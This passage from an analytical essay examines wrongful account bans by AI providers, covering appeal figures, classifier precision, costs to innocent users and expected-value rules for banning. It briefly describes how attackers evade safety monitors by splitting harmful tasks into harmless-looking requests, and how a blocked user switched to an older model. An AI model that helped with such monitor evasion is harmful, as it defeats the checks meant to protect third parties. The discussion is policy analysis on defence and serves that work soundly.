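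In the latest period there were only 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans, and the people who appealed were probably not typical of those banned. Someone who runs a thousand spam accounts, for example, has little reason to appeal each ban. If most of the bans that weren't appealed were like that, 10.6% is too high an estimate of the share of all bans that were wrongful.

Some innocent users don't appeal either. They may miss the email or find it easier to switch to another company's chatbot. A penetration tester may have signed a contract that forbids them from describing a client's systems to anyone, including Anthropic's reviewers. Each innocent user who doesn't appeal pushes the true rate of wrongful bans further above 0.37%.

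Reviewers can also mistakenly believe a cover story and restore an attacker's account, or reject an honest explanation. The second mistake is especially likely with decomposed misuse, because the reviewer may be looking at the same history that led to the flag. Appeals are much better at correcting mistakes about facts, such as the user's country, than mistakes about what the user intended.

Users usually have to supply new evidence to correct a mistake about intent, which is difficult when they don't know what they are accused of. In *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, rvarella, a user whose ban OpenAI upheld, asked how anyone could disprove an accusation they didn't understand. We can't tell from the thread whether that ban was wrong.

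### What the totals would mean under different assumptions

Suppose that a fraction *a* of wrongly banned users appeal, and that reviewers grant a fraction *g* of those appeals but never reverse a correct ban. Then

wrongful bans = reversals / (*a* × *g*)

The table applies this to the first half of 2026. The assumptions are invented, and those for the fifth row also include reviewers reversing some correct bans.

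| Assumptions | Wrongful bans | Share of all bans |
|---|---:|---:|
| Every wrongly banned user appeals, and reviewers make no mistakes | 42,000 | 0.37% |
| People who appeal are typical of all banned users, and reviewers make no mistakes | 1.2 million | 10.6% |
| 20% of wrongly banned users appeal, and reviewers make no mistakes | 210,000 | 1.8% |
| 20% appeal, and reviewers grant half of their appeals | 420,000 | 3.7% |
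| 20% appeal, and reviewers grant 80% of their appeals and 5% of everyone else's | 147,000 | 1.3% |
| 5% appeal, and reviewers grant half of their appeals | 1.7 million | 15% |

All six rows fit the published totals. The last row shows that the share of bans that are wrong can exceed the overturn rate. If innocent users appeal only slightly more often than guilty ones and reviewers miss half of the valid appeals, more than 10.6% of bans could be wrong. I doubt the true figure is that high, because many bans probably involve spam or blocked countries, but the totals don't rule it out.

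The 42,000 figure is also not strictly a lower limit, because in the fifth row about 18,000 of the reversals restored accounts that Anthropic had been right to ban.

### How many of these bans were for hidden projects?

Bans for decomposed misuse are probably too few to noticeably affect these totals, even if every one was wrong. Suppose that 10,000 of the bans were for decomposed misuse, about 12 times the 832 cyber-related bans that Anthropic analyzed, and that all 10,000 were wrong. If those users appealed at the average rate, they would have filed about 350 of the 398,000 appeals. Even if they all won, their cases would make up less than 1% of reversals.

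The number of bans suggests that most of them involved something simpler than judging a user's intent. Anthropic banned about 63,000 accounts a day in the first half of 2026. Reviewing each one for ten minutes would have required about 1,300 people working eight hours every day. Automated systems therefore probably made most of the decisions with little or no human review, which is easier to justify for a stolen payment card than for a judgment about intent.

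Access violations seem to be common, even among paying customers. Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude* (2026) cites a Russian newspaper's analysis of documents that Anthropic prepared for its stock-market listing. According to the analysis, an estimated 5% to 7% of the company's revenue from January to September 2026 came from people who resold access or used Claude in unsupported countries. The estimate doesn't show how many accounts these customers had or how many of them Anthropic banned, but it makes it plausible that access violations account for a large part of the company's bans.

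IT之家 also mentions a user who lost an account 15 minutes after opening it, before sending any messages. If that is accurate, the ban can't have been based on request history.

The EU's Digital Services Act may provide a source for a breakdown, because it requires online services to report how they moderate content, using standard templates. The templates cover actions against illegal content and against breaches of a service's own rules, the number of appeals, and the use and accuracy of automated moderation. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers May to December 2025. Its overview describes several detection methods, including classifiers built from Claude models and a system that compares uploaded images with known images of child sexual abuse, but gives no counts by reason or by degree of automation. Anthropic put its data in separate templates, which it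 completed as far as it considered practicable, because the format doesn't always suit a service like Claude.ai.

The templates can't be used to break down the 11.4 million bans, because they cover an earlier period and only the parts of Claude.ai that fall under the Act. Anthropic also didn't have to have them independently audited. The accounting firm KPMG says the yearly external audit applies to platforms designated as very large, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Anthropic calculated that it was well below that threshold in the six months to October 2025.

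### What error rates have companies published for their classifiers?

Companies have been more forthcoming about the classifiers that score individual messages. The table lists the main figures, including some from earlier sections.

| Classifier | Test material | Published result | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's weapons classifiers, 2025 | Chemistry exam questions | Wrongly flagged 1.5% of general questions and 26% of specialist ones | Question |
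| Anthropic's newer weapons classifiers, 2026 | Real traffic | Flagged 0.05%, rightly or wrongly | Exchange |
| Safeguards on Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Real use | Affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average | Session |
| OpenAI's classifier for the topic of cybersecurity, 2026 | Sample resembling real traffic | Recall above 90%, no precision given | Message |
| OpenAI's monitor for risky cyber content, 2026 | Deliberately difficult examples | Precision of 37.1% for prompts and 24.1% for responses | Message |

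None of these figures is a rate per account. The OpenAI results come from the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which documents the safety tests for a programming model. A fast classifier first picks out content related to cybersecurity. A slower model, the monitor, then classifies it as harmful, high-risk dual-use or less serious.

OpenAI's monitor caught 77.8% of the risky prompts in the test and 88.8% of the risky responses. But OpenAI's cybersecurity experts put nearly two thirds of the flagged prompts, and three quarters of the flagged responses, in a less serious category. OpenAI says it accepted lower precision to catch as many dangerous interactions as possible.

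OpenAI filled the test with borderline cases and with jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed, so these results are less alarming than they would be for ordinary traffic. Most real requests are much easier to classify, which should raise precision, but risky requests are also much rarer than in the test, which lowers it. Precision in everyday use could therefore be higher or lower than in the test.

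OpenAI doesn't say what share of the test prompts were risky, so we can't work out the monitor's false positive rate. If 10% were risky, the monitor wrongly flagged about 15% of the harmless prompts. If 30% were, it wrongly flagged about 57% of the harmless ones. The risky share can't have been higher than 43%, because the monitor would then have had to flag more harmless prompts than the test contained.

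The experts also labelled the content of requests, not the people who sent them. If a penetration tester with a client's permission asks for help with a complex exploit, "high-risk dual-use" is the correct label, and the flag counts as a success. A monitor with 100% precision on this test could therefore still flag innocent professionals.

OpenAI uses the monitor's results to judge accounts. It tracks each account's risk over time through "strikes", and expert reviewers examine some of the more serious cases. It also considers signs of intent. These steps could make bans much more accurate than individual flags, but OpenAI gives no figure for strikes or bans. The company calls enforcement against accounts "relatively coarse-grained" and expects its monitoring to flag some valuable work.

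OpenAI lists the limited precision of its monitoring as a remaining risk, because reviewers may take longer to find a real attacker when they also have to check false positives. It also lists the risk of attackers splitting a complex attack into steps that each look low-risk, which it calls "mosaic decomposition" and describes as under-studied. Lowering the monitor's threshold enough to catch these steps would also flag far more requests from students and programmers.

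Neither OpenAI's system card nor Anthropic's transparency figures include the precision of account-level flags, and no other AI company appears to publish it.

### OpenAI's mistaken cyber flags in February 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 with new monitoring, because it was the first model the company treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI warned at the time that the monitoring might affect developers and security professionals while the company calibrated its classifiers.

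People who triggered the checks kept their accounts, but OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that the company rerouted their high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, an older and less capable model. They could regain the new model by verifying their identity. OpenAI acknowledged that the system might occasionally flag work unrelated to cybersecurity. It expected the checks to affect "a very small portion of traffic", but didn't give a percentage or say how many users it had flagged by mistake.

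A small share of traffic could still involve many people. Fortune (2026) reported that Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, had more than 1.6 million weekly users by early March, more than triple the number before the new model's release. If OpenAI had wrongly rerouted 1% of a million users, it would have affected 10,000 people.

Some of them wouldn't have known, because at first only a test version of the command-line tool displayed a notice when OpenAI switched models. In *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on the technology forum Hacker News, one user describes noticing on 12 February that Codex was slower and felt different. The user turned on detailed logs and found that GPT-5.2 had produced the response. They later wrote that the problem had returned even after they verified their identity. The log is good evidence that OpenAI switched the model, but it doesn't contain the reason. In *Introducing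 GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's own forum, another user accused the company of locking people out with false cybersecurity alarms, but gave no evidence about any particular account.

Developers who discussed the rerouting also mentioned a bug that had wrongly flagged people for cyber abuse and that OpenAI had apparently fixed. The February errors may therefore have had two causes. If the monitor misclassifies a security researcher as an attacker, it will probably misclassify the next researcher too. Better classification won't help if the monitor classifies a request correctly but a bug attaches the result to the wrong account. A count of everyone rerouted by mistake would include both kinds of error, so it would be a poor measure of the monitor's accuracy.

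OpenAI said it planned to replace most account-level checks with checks on individual requests. A mistake would then affect one answer instead of a person's access to the model.

### The wrongful suspensions of 5 June 2026

In June, OpenAI suspended an undisclosed number of accounts by mistake. Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a monitoring service's copy of OpenAI's status notices, shows that OpenAI began investigating at 1:26 pm on 5 June and announced about two hours later that "an issue" had caused incorrect suspensions. OpenAI declared its services recovered at 4:09 pm but was still finding more affected users that evening. It closed the incident at 6:16 the next morning, almost 17 hours after it began investigating.

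OpenAI admitted and corrected this error, but it probably provides little evidence about detectors. The sudden start and the large-scale repair suggest a software fault, such as a program that suspended the wrong list of accounts. But a classifier update with a badly chosen threshold could look much the same from outside, and OpenAI didn't specify the cause in its notices.

Whether wrongful bans came from a software fault or from ordinary classifier mistakes matters because a provider can often find everyone affected by a software fault in its own records and restore their accounts together, without any of them having to write a convincing appeal. Ordinary classifier mistakes are scattered over months and concentrated among people who do unusual work, and providers don't announce them in status notices. If a company counts only successful appeals, as Anthropic does, accounts that it restores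 on its own initiative may not appear in its figures.

The date of a ban doesn't show whether it was a mistake. The forum user rvarella received a ban email on 5 June and assumed the fault had caused it. OpenAI's support staff confirmed there had been a known issue, but after checking the records they replied that the appropriate team had reviewed the account and upheld the ban. OpenAI presumably made some correct bans that day too, and it may have failed to recognise some of the wrongful ones.

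OpenAI's *Small Number of Users Have Incorrectly Cancelled Subscription* (2026) describes a second fault that month, which affected subscriptions on 25 and 26 June. It is easy to confuse with a wave of bans, but OpenAI didn't describe it as a wrongful suspension. In *Reports of Widespread False-Positive Account Suspensions*, the user cucumberEl reported that OpenAI suspended their account on one of those days, four days after they renewed a subscription, and suspected a wave of mistaken enforcement. A support employee moved the discussion to a private case, so no outcome is public.

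Other complaints are about accusations of hacking. The user who started *My Pro 5x Account Received a False "Cyber Abuse" Warning Email* denied having done anything that could reasonably count as abuse and asked which request had caused the warning. OpenAI does tell some users that their conversations have "multiple flags" for possible cybersecurity risk, so a history of ordinary programming could plausibly lead to such a warning. But these reports are unverified, since an attacker could write the same post and forum readers can't see the account.

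Complaints are useful for finding problems, especially when many people report the same thing at once. But we can't calculate the rate of wrongful bans from them, because we don't know how many innocent users were banned and didn't complain, or how many of those who complained were innocent.

### Which figures would settle the matter?

The most useful figure would be the precision of flags for decomposed misuse, measured by a blind audit. The provider would mix a random sample of flagged accounts with unflagged ones and have reviewers assess them all without knowing which were which. Reviewers who know that an account was flagged may look for reasons to agree with the detector.

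A random sample of 400 flagged accounts would be enough for the audit to estimate precision to within about five percentage points, if the reviewers judged them correctly. This is much easier than measuring the base rate, because reviewers only have to check accounts the detector has already flagged.

Reviewers' mistakes would be a bigger problem than the sample size. Suppose that only 1% of flagged accounts are malicious, and that reviewers recognise 90% of those but also condemn 2% of the innocent ones. They would judge about 2.9% of the accounts malicious, nearly three times the true share. The provider could correct for this by including accounts whose owners it knows to be innocent, such as security testers whose clients have confirmed the work, and by including confirmed attackers. If reviewers condemn a fraction *e* of the innocent accounts and recognise a fraction *s* of the malicious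 ones, then

true precision = (share judged malicious − *e*) / (*s* − *e*)

The correction works only if the known cases are as hard to classify as the rest. The attackers a provider has caught and confirmed may be the careless ones, and testers with helpful clients may be unusually easy to clear.

Reviewers should also be allowed to answer that they can't tell. If they judge 120 of 400 flagged accounts malicious and 200 innocent, and can't decide about the other 80, the provider should report a precision between 30% and 50%. Forcing a decision on those 80 would hide the cases that matter most here, where innocent and malicious histories look alike.

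The provider would need to report precision separately for flagged, restricted and banned accounts. Human reviewers might catch enough of a very imprecise detector's mistakes to make bans fairly reliable, or they might approve nearly everything it flags. Publishing the number of accounts at each stage, broken down by reason, would show how much the review changes. If the provider also published the number of accounts the detector examined, readers could estimate an innocent user's chance of being flagged.

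Appeal figures would be more informative if the provider also divided them by reason, counted the accounts involved, and gave separate totals for software faults and for bans it reversed without an appeal. In a second audit, Anthropic could choose 1,000 bans at random from those that nobody appealed and review them as if somebody had. If 1% of them were wrong, that would suggest about 110,000 wrongful bans in the first half of 2026 beyond those it had already reversed.

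## What does a wrongful ban cost, and when is the risk justified?

A wrongly banned user may lose a few hours of work or years of saved records, while an attacker the provider misses may rob thousands of people. So the provider can't decide whether to ban a flagged account based on precision alone. It also has to compare the harm the ban would prevent with what an innocent user would lose.

### What wrongly banned users lose

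On 18 April 2026, Anthropic suspended more than 60 Claude accounts at Belo, an Argentine company whose app handles international transfers, currency exchange and prepaid cards. In its notice, Anthropic cited "a high volume of signals" that violated its usage policy, but didn't identify the signals or the rule they broke. It wrote that its staff had reviewed them to validate the automated findings, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning*.

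Belo's technology chief, Pato Molina, complained on X that the company could appeal only through a Google form. Mint reports that Anthropic restored the accounts more than 15 hours after the complaint went viral, and apologised. Molina wrote that the ban was "apparently" a false positive. Nobody has published what the signals were, so the case may not have involved decomposed misuse. But if staff reviewed the signals, their review didn't prevent the mistake.

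Belo's employees lost access to their conversation histories and to the connections they had built between Claude and other tools. If 60 people each lost a day's work worth $200, the suspension cost the company $12,000. The real figure could be lower, since 18 April was a Saturday, or higher, if important work stopped. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public database of AI incidents, classifies the harm as economic.

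A disputed ban from October 2026 involved work that is easier to mistake for an attack. OpenAI disabled the account of log4j, a pseudonymous security researcher, for "Cyber Abuse" about two days after log4j posted about gaining full control of their own Samsung television. CafeF's *Chuyên gia bảo mật bị OpenAI khóa tài khoản "oan"* (2026) reports log4j's account. Log4j said they had only reverse-engineered software on their own machine, taking it apart to see how it worked, and had never used OpenAI's models to find or exploit vulnerabilities. They estimated their loss at about $500, plus some saved usage allowances.

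OpenAI has not confirmed which activity it flagged, and nothing shows that the television was the reason. But Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, said that nobody should lose an account just for reverse-engineering devices. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* reports that Gogineni called the blocks largely accidental and said OpenAI was fixing the problem. His statements support log4j's complaint, but they aren't a finding about log4j's account.

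Some reversals are much faster. Anthropic suspended Peter Steinberger, creator of the AI agent platform OpenClaw, in April 2026 and reinstated him within hours. Mint's *Anthropic blocks OpenClaw's founder from accessing Claude AI, reverses decision in hours* reports that Steinberger blamed the suspension on his attempts to get a Claude feature working with OpenClaw, and that Anthropic gave no official reason. He and Molina both drew wide attention on X, so their cases are a poor guide to how long other people wait. *Пользователи ChatGPT жалуются на внезапные блокировки аккаунтов без предупреждения* (2026) describes a ChatGPT customer of about four years who said OpenAI had rejected two appeals automatically, one in about a minute. That complaint is unverified, and the ban may have been correct.

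Users in the same wave of complaints said they had lost their conversations, notes and saved memory along with the service. For a novelist or a student, these records may matter far more than the subscription. They may also be the best evidence of innocence, because a novelist who can no longer open the conversations can't point a reviewer to the chapters that explain the questions about poison.

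A wrongful ban does more damage when a company depends on one supplier. Belo also had access to Google's Gemini, but Molina said that switching would mean losing the conversation history and the processes built around Claude. Keeping a second service ready would reduce the damage, but the company would have to train staff on both and split its records between them, even if it is never banned. Approved professionals can lose access too. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user whom OpenAI had cleared for its cyber models reports losing access to them because of a technical fault, although the user kept the account.

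A refusal is usually much easier to work around than an account ban. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* (2026) describes a developer, Jarred Walton, whose checks on his own software were blocked by Claude Opus 5.5. He switched to an older Claude model and continued. A ban would have removed his access to both models.

Wrongful bans can also change the behaviour of people who keep their accounts. Matt Brown, a security consultant, described restrictions similar to log4j's and said that overcautious safeguards were pushing him to invest in hardware and other models. He has used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model (anyone can download and run it), to find hidden Bluetooth commands in the gas monitor on his propane tank. log4j started buying equipment about two weeks before the ban, because OpenAI's cyber safeguards kept triggering, and bought three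 more machines afterwards. log4j thinks such a purchase makes sense only for someone with $50,000 to $100,000 to spare.

These two people switched providers instead of dropping the subject, but two anecdotes aren't enough to tell how common either response is. A student who can't afford another provider might stop asking about malware. The provider's policy would have caused that loss, but no count of bans or appeals would include it. If each wrongful ban led ten other people to give up useful work worth $100 each, it would cost $1,000 on top of the banned user's own loss.

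### What a missed attacker can do

Anthropic's 2026 threat report describes serious harm that people did using Claude before the company stopped them. A Russian espionage operation stole more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies from a government technology authority in North Africa. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to force the victim to pay. In another attack, they broke into a software company and reached the data of about 200 organisations it served.

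An earlier ban wouldn't have prevented all of this harm, since skilled criminals stole data before they had AI. Some attacks also move too fast for a review of long request histories. One intruder went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

Waiting for more evidence therefore reduces the harm a ban can prevent. Suppose another month of requests would raise the probability of guilt from 1% to 10%, but the remaining preventable harm would fall from $1 million to $50,000 in that time. The expected benefit of a ban would drop from $10,000 to $5,000, even though the provider would be much surer of its decision.

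A ban can also harm an innocent customer when the activity really is malicious. For about three weeks, the ShinyHunters affiliates used an AI key stolen from one victim to attack other organisations. Disabling the key would have stopped the attackers from using it, but the victim would also have lost service.

Recent tests suggest that a hacker who isn't flagged could now do more damage. The UK government's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. In December 2026 it reported that two OpenAI models had taken over the network without human help. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run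 took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so an attacker with similar access would need little money or time.

But a customer would not have had the same access. AISI turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error let the models reach internal systems from the start. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) quotes the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying it is possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. The NCSC also warned against reading the test as proof that the models could reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

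A ban is valuable only to the extent that other safeguards fail. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A higher refusal rate leaves less for a ban to prevent when the attack is open. It is less reassuring for decomposed misuse, where a harmful task is split into requests that may each look acceptable, so the model may have no reason to refuse them.

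In biology, the possible harm is much larger and the evidence that AI makes it more likely is weaker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. This is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent virologists. It is much weaker evidence about the stronger models of late 2026, or about a trained biologist who is missing one step.

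Experts may get more out of a model. MIT Media Lab's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* recounts how the scientist Kevin Esvelt asked ChatGPT in 2023 to help assemble a pathogen that could cause mass death. ChatGPT gave accurate instructions, including which materials to buy. Esvelt packed the unassembled pieces in a box, which a colleague took to a White House meeting on biological risks. However, Esvelt already had the training to recognise that the instructions were correct and to use them.

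The harm from fraud is smaller and much better documented. The News International's *From dating scams to fake lawyers* reports OpenAI's estimate that one fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men probably defrauded hundreds of victims a month. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI found evidence of hundreds of victims and losses in the thousands of dollars from a separate operation in Poipet, Cambodia. Some of the people running such scams may be trafficking victims.

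### When does a ban do more good than harm?

Let *p* be the probability that a flagged account is malicious, *H* the harm that a ban would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of the ban if it isn't. If the provider bans the account, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*, because there is a 1 − *p* chance that the user is innocent. If it does nothing, the expected cost is *p* × *H*. Banning is therefore better when

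*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Dividing both sides by *p* × *C* gives the minimum ratio of harm prevented to the cost of a wrongful ban:

*H* / *C* > (1 − *p*) / *p*

| Probability that the account is malicious | Harm prevented must exceed the cost of a wrongful ban by a factor of |
|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 999 |
| 0.9% | 110 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 90% | 0.11 |

At a precision of 0.9%, as in the example with 10 million accounts, banning flagged accounts is justified only if each correct ban prevents about 110 times as much harm as a wrongful ban causes. If a wrongful ban costs an innocent user $1,000, each correct ban must prevent at least $110,000 of harm.

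*H* is only the harm the ban would prevent, so it excludes harm the attacker has already done or would do anyway with another tool. If an attacker would steal $1 million but the ban would prevent only a tenth of that, *H* is $100,000. The rule also compares a ban only with doing nothing. If a milder measure would prevent most of the harm, only the additional harm a ban would prevent can justify it.

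The average cost of a wrongful ban, *C*, depends on how well appeals work. Suppose a wrongful ban costs $200 if the provider soon reverses it and $5,000 if it never does. If 20% of innocent users appeal and half of them succeed, the average cost is $4,520. If 90% appeal and 90% of those succeed, it falls to about $1,100. A provider with good appeals can therefore justify bans on weaker evidence than a provider that rejects honest explanations.

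Some people would reject this kind of calculation because it would justify any number of wrongful bans if the benefit to strangers were large enough. William Blackstone, an eighteenth-century English jurist, wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, this makes *C* ten times *H*, so a provider would need to be about 91% sure before banning an account. But Blackstone was writing about criminal punishment, and losing access to a chatbot is much less serious than losing one's liberty, so a provider could reasonably accept a lower standard than a court. It should still remember that the 110 innocent people bear the whole burden of a policy that mostly benefits others.

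### Does the risk of catastrophe justify banning on weak evidence?

People who favour low thresholds can point out that a catastrophe would outweigh a very large number of lost subscriptions. In the example with 10 million accounts, the provider wrongly bans about 10,000 people to stop 90 offenders. If each wrongful ban costs $1,000, the total is $10 million. A pandemic might cost $10 trillion, so the 90 correct bans would be worthwhile if together they lowered the chance of one by more than 1 in a million.

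A provider may also be unable to wait for better evidence. A fraud investigator can look for victims and payments, but the first clear proof of a biological attack might be the attack itself. In Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, Anthropic says that sophisticated actors exploit the dual-use nature of biology to keep "plausible deniability". If they succeed, a provider that waits until it is 50% sure of misuse may never ban them.

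This is a serious argument, but it depends on how much a provider's bans lower the chance of a pandemic, which nobody can measure. No experiment could distinguish a reduction of 1 in a million from one of 1 in a billion, and at the lower figure the benefit would be only $10,000.

The same tiny probabilities also count against bans. If the 10,000 innocent people include researchers who work on vaccines or disease surveillance, banning them could raise the chance of a pandemic, and a rise of 1 in a million would cancel the benefit. Esvelt has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI and wants AI companies to block a wider range of biology. But he also tests chatbots by posing as a crime writer who needs plausible ways to spread a virus, so a provider with a low enough threshold for bans might well ban him.

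Another objection is that a banned attacker can go elsewhere. The operator of the covert virology platform that Anthropic banned was back within days, and an attacker may also be able to use a rival company's model or an open-weight one. Innocent users can switch too, which lowers *C*, but they are usually less prepared. A criminal who expects bans may keep spare accounts and store the project outside the chatbot. Belo, by contrast, had built its daily work around one supplier.

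How much this weakens the case for bans depends on how far the alternatives lag behind. The NCSC's Peter Haigh, relying on AISI's findings, put the lag of open-weight models at four to six months and expected cyber abilities comparable to Astra's to become openly available during 2027. The lag was longer in AISI's 2025 evaluations, at six to ten months according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But AISI cautions that its measurements don't predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in ability. Until they do, a ban from the strongest models can deny an attacker something hard to replace, though it achieves much less if the attacker only needs help with a phishing email.

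Cutting off access can also weaken defence. In 2026 the US government blocked foreign access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone. Security researcher Katie Moussouris argued that this would hurt defenders more than attackers, because the restrictions didn't cover open-weight models or Chinese alternatives. According to Techzine's *'Fix this code'*, more than a hundred security leaders asked the government to reverse the decision. They were objecting to a measure that removed every user, so their argument applies to account bans only where most of the banned users are defenders, as they would be at 0.9% precision among people who do security work.

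### How the answer differs between fraud, hacking and biology

The table applies the rule to one typical account in each field. All the inputs are invented. For biology, the expected harm is the $10 trillion cost of a pandemic multiplied by the chance that one malicious account leads to it. That chance is 1 in 100,000 in one column and 1 in 10 million in the other.

| | Fraud | Hacking | Biology, higher chance | Biology, lower chance |
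|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Expected further harm if the account is malicious | $100,000 | $1 million | $100 million | $1 million |
| Share that a ban prevents | 10% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Harm prevented | $10,000 | $100,000 | $50 million | $500,000 |
| Cost of a wrongful ban | $500 | $10,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Ban if the probability of guilt is above | 4.8% | 9.1% | 0.1% | 9.1% |

A flag that is right 0.9% of the time would justify a ban only in the column with the higher chance of a pandemic. In the other three columns, the provider would need evidence five to ten times as strong, though still well short of proof.

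For fraud, providers can often get that evidence. Scammers leave behind victims, payments and fake websites, and WhatsApp tipped OpenAI off about the Poipet operation. The harm also builds up one victim at a time, so a provider that spends another week investigating will usually allow some losses but not a disaster. Providers therefore have little reason to ban people based on their questions alone.

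Hacking leaves evidence too, but the harm can come within hours and innocent users have more to lose. A penetration tester who loses an account mid-contract may miss a deadline, and the client's weaknesses may go unfixed for longer. The threshold depends on how easily attackers can replace the model. If a ban prevented half of the harm instead of a tenth, the required probability would fall from 9.1% to 2%. This favours stricter enforcement on a new model with unusual abilities, and more tolerance once open-weight models can match it.

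For biology, changing a single guess by a factor of 100 moves the threshold for a ban from 0.1% to 9.1%. A provider that accepts the higher guess, and so the 0.1% threshold, should ban nearly everyone it seriously suspects, including hundreds of legitimate researchers for each attacker, while one that accepts the lower guess should leave most suspects alone. The trial by Hong and colleagues gives reason to doubt the higher guess for novices using mid-2025 models, but it leaves the question open for skilled people using current ones. People who disagree about biology bans mostly disagree about this guess, so a more accurate detector would not resolve the dispute.

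### How large platforms set a budget for mistakes

Social networks have faced the same choice for years. *Predictive Response Optimization* (Wilson, Goh and colleagues, 2025) describes the traditional approach, in which a network can set a budget for its classifier's mistakes. Under a false-positive budget, the company picks the lowest threshold that flags no more than, say, 0.1% of innocent users. Under a precision budget, at least a certain share of flags must be correct. Within either limit, engineers try to catch as much abuse as they can.

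The two budgets can lead to very different policies when misuse is rare. The detector with 0.9% precision stays within a false-positive budget of 0.1%, but it would fail even a 10% precision budget. The precision budget is closer to the decision rule because it limits how many innocent people the company harms for each offender it stops, while a false-positive budget limits only the total number harmed.

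A provider can stay within a strict precision budget and still make bad decisions near the threshold. Suppose it bans 1,000 accounts. 900 of them each have a 96% probability of guilt, and the other 100 each have a 36% probability. Overall precision is 90%, yet each of those 100 people is probably innocent. The rule has to apply to each account's probability, not to the average across all banned accounts.

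Wilson and colleagues argue that companies should choose actions directly instead of concentrating on classification. Their system, which they built at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, tries to minimise total abuse while keeping several costs, such as lost users, within fixed limits. For spam, a simplified version of what it minimises is

spam posts allowed + *w* × legitimate posts blocked

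The weight *w* is the number of spam posts that are as bad as one wrongly blocked post. For account bans, the weight is *C* / *H*, the number of missed offenders that are as bad as one wrongful ban. Banning at 0.9% precision makes sense only if that weight is below about 1/110.

Meta's system adjusts its weights automatically, using the previous day's data, to stop as much abuse as possible within the budget. The weights aren't based on a judgment about how much an innocent user's loss matters. Wilson and colleagues treat an unused budget as a sign that the system is too lenient. That may be sensible for bots that copy data from Instagram, where the abuse never stops. But an AI provider that used up a fixed allowance of wrongful bans every month would harm innocent people even in months when there was almost nobody to catch.

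In two-week trials, the system cut such copying by 59% on Instagram and 4.5% on Facebook compared with hand-written rules, without reducing legitimate use on the measures Meta tracked. The system already counted lost days of activity and bug reports as harms, but Meta still saw signs that it was acting against too many people on its mobile website. When it added a measure of their experience, the number of users leaving fell by 68%.

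An AI provider could make the same mistake by counting only cancelled subscriptions and complaints. A virologist who abandons a line of research, or a student who stops asking about malware, may keep paying and never complain. The provider would also struggle to measure the benefits of a ban. Meta can count the requests its rules identify as automated copying and see within days whether an action reduced them. But a provider that bans someone for decomposed misuse may never learn whether there was a harmful project to stop.

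## How can a provider act on weak evidence without banning innocent users?

A provider can use a weak flag to decide which accounts to examine, and ban only those where further evidence confirms the suspicion. Meanwhile, it can delay or withhold individual answers, which harms an innocent user much less than losing the account. It can also let professionals prove who they are in advance, and make its mistakes less harmful and easier to undo. These measures can all reduce wrongful bans, but some do little to stop misuse that is split into harmless-looking requests.

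### A second look before a ban

The detector in the example with 10 million accounts flags 90 attackers and about 10,000 innocent users. Suppose staff review every flagged account, correctly confirming 90% of the attackers and wrongly confirming 1% of the innocent users. The provider then bans 81 attackers and about 100 innocent people, a precision of about 45%, compared with 0.9% if it had banned every flagged account. The review has a likelihood ratio of 90 (90% divided by 1%), so confirmation multiplies the odds that a flagged user is an attacker by 90.

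The review lets nine more attackers escape. At 20 minutes per account, it also takes about 3,400 hours, roughly a year of full-time work for two people. If the detector produced this many flags every month, the provider would need about 20 reviewers. They would spend nearly all their time reading innocent people's conversations, which reduces those people's privacy even if the reviewers ban nobody.

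A provider can save time by reserving careful investigation for the most worrying cases. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes this approach for conversations that suggest someone may be planning violence. A limited subset of cases gets a deeper investigation, with structured criteria and extra context.

The assumption that reviewers wrongly confirm only 1% of innocent users is optimistic. The detector picked the 10,000 innocent accounts because they resemble an attacker's, so reviewers who read only the same history are likely to make many of the same mistakes. Anthropic told Belo that staff had validated the signals on Belo's accounts, but it still had to reverse the suspensions.

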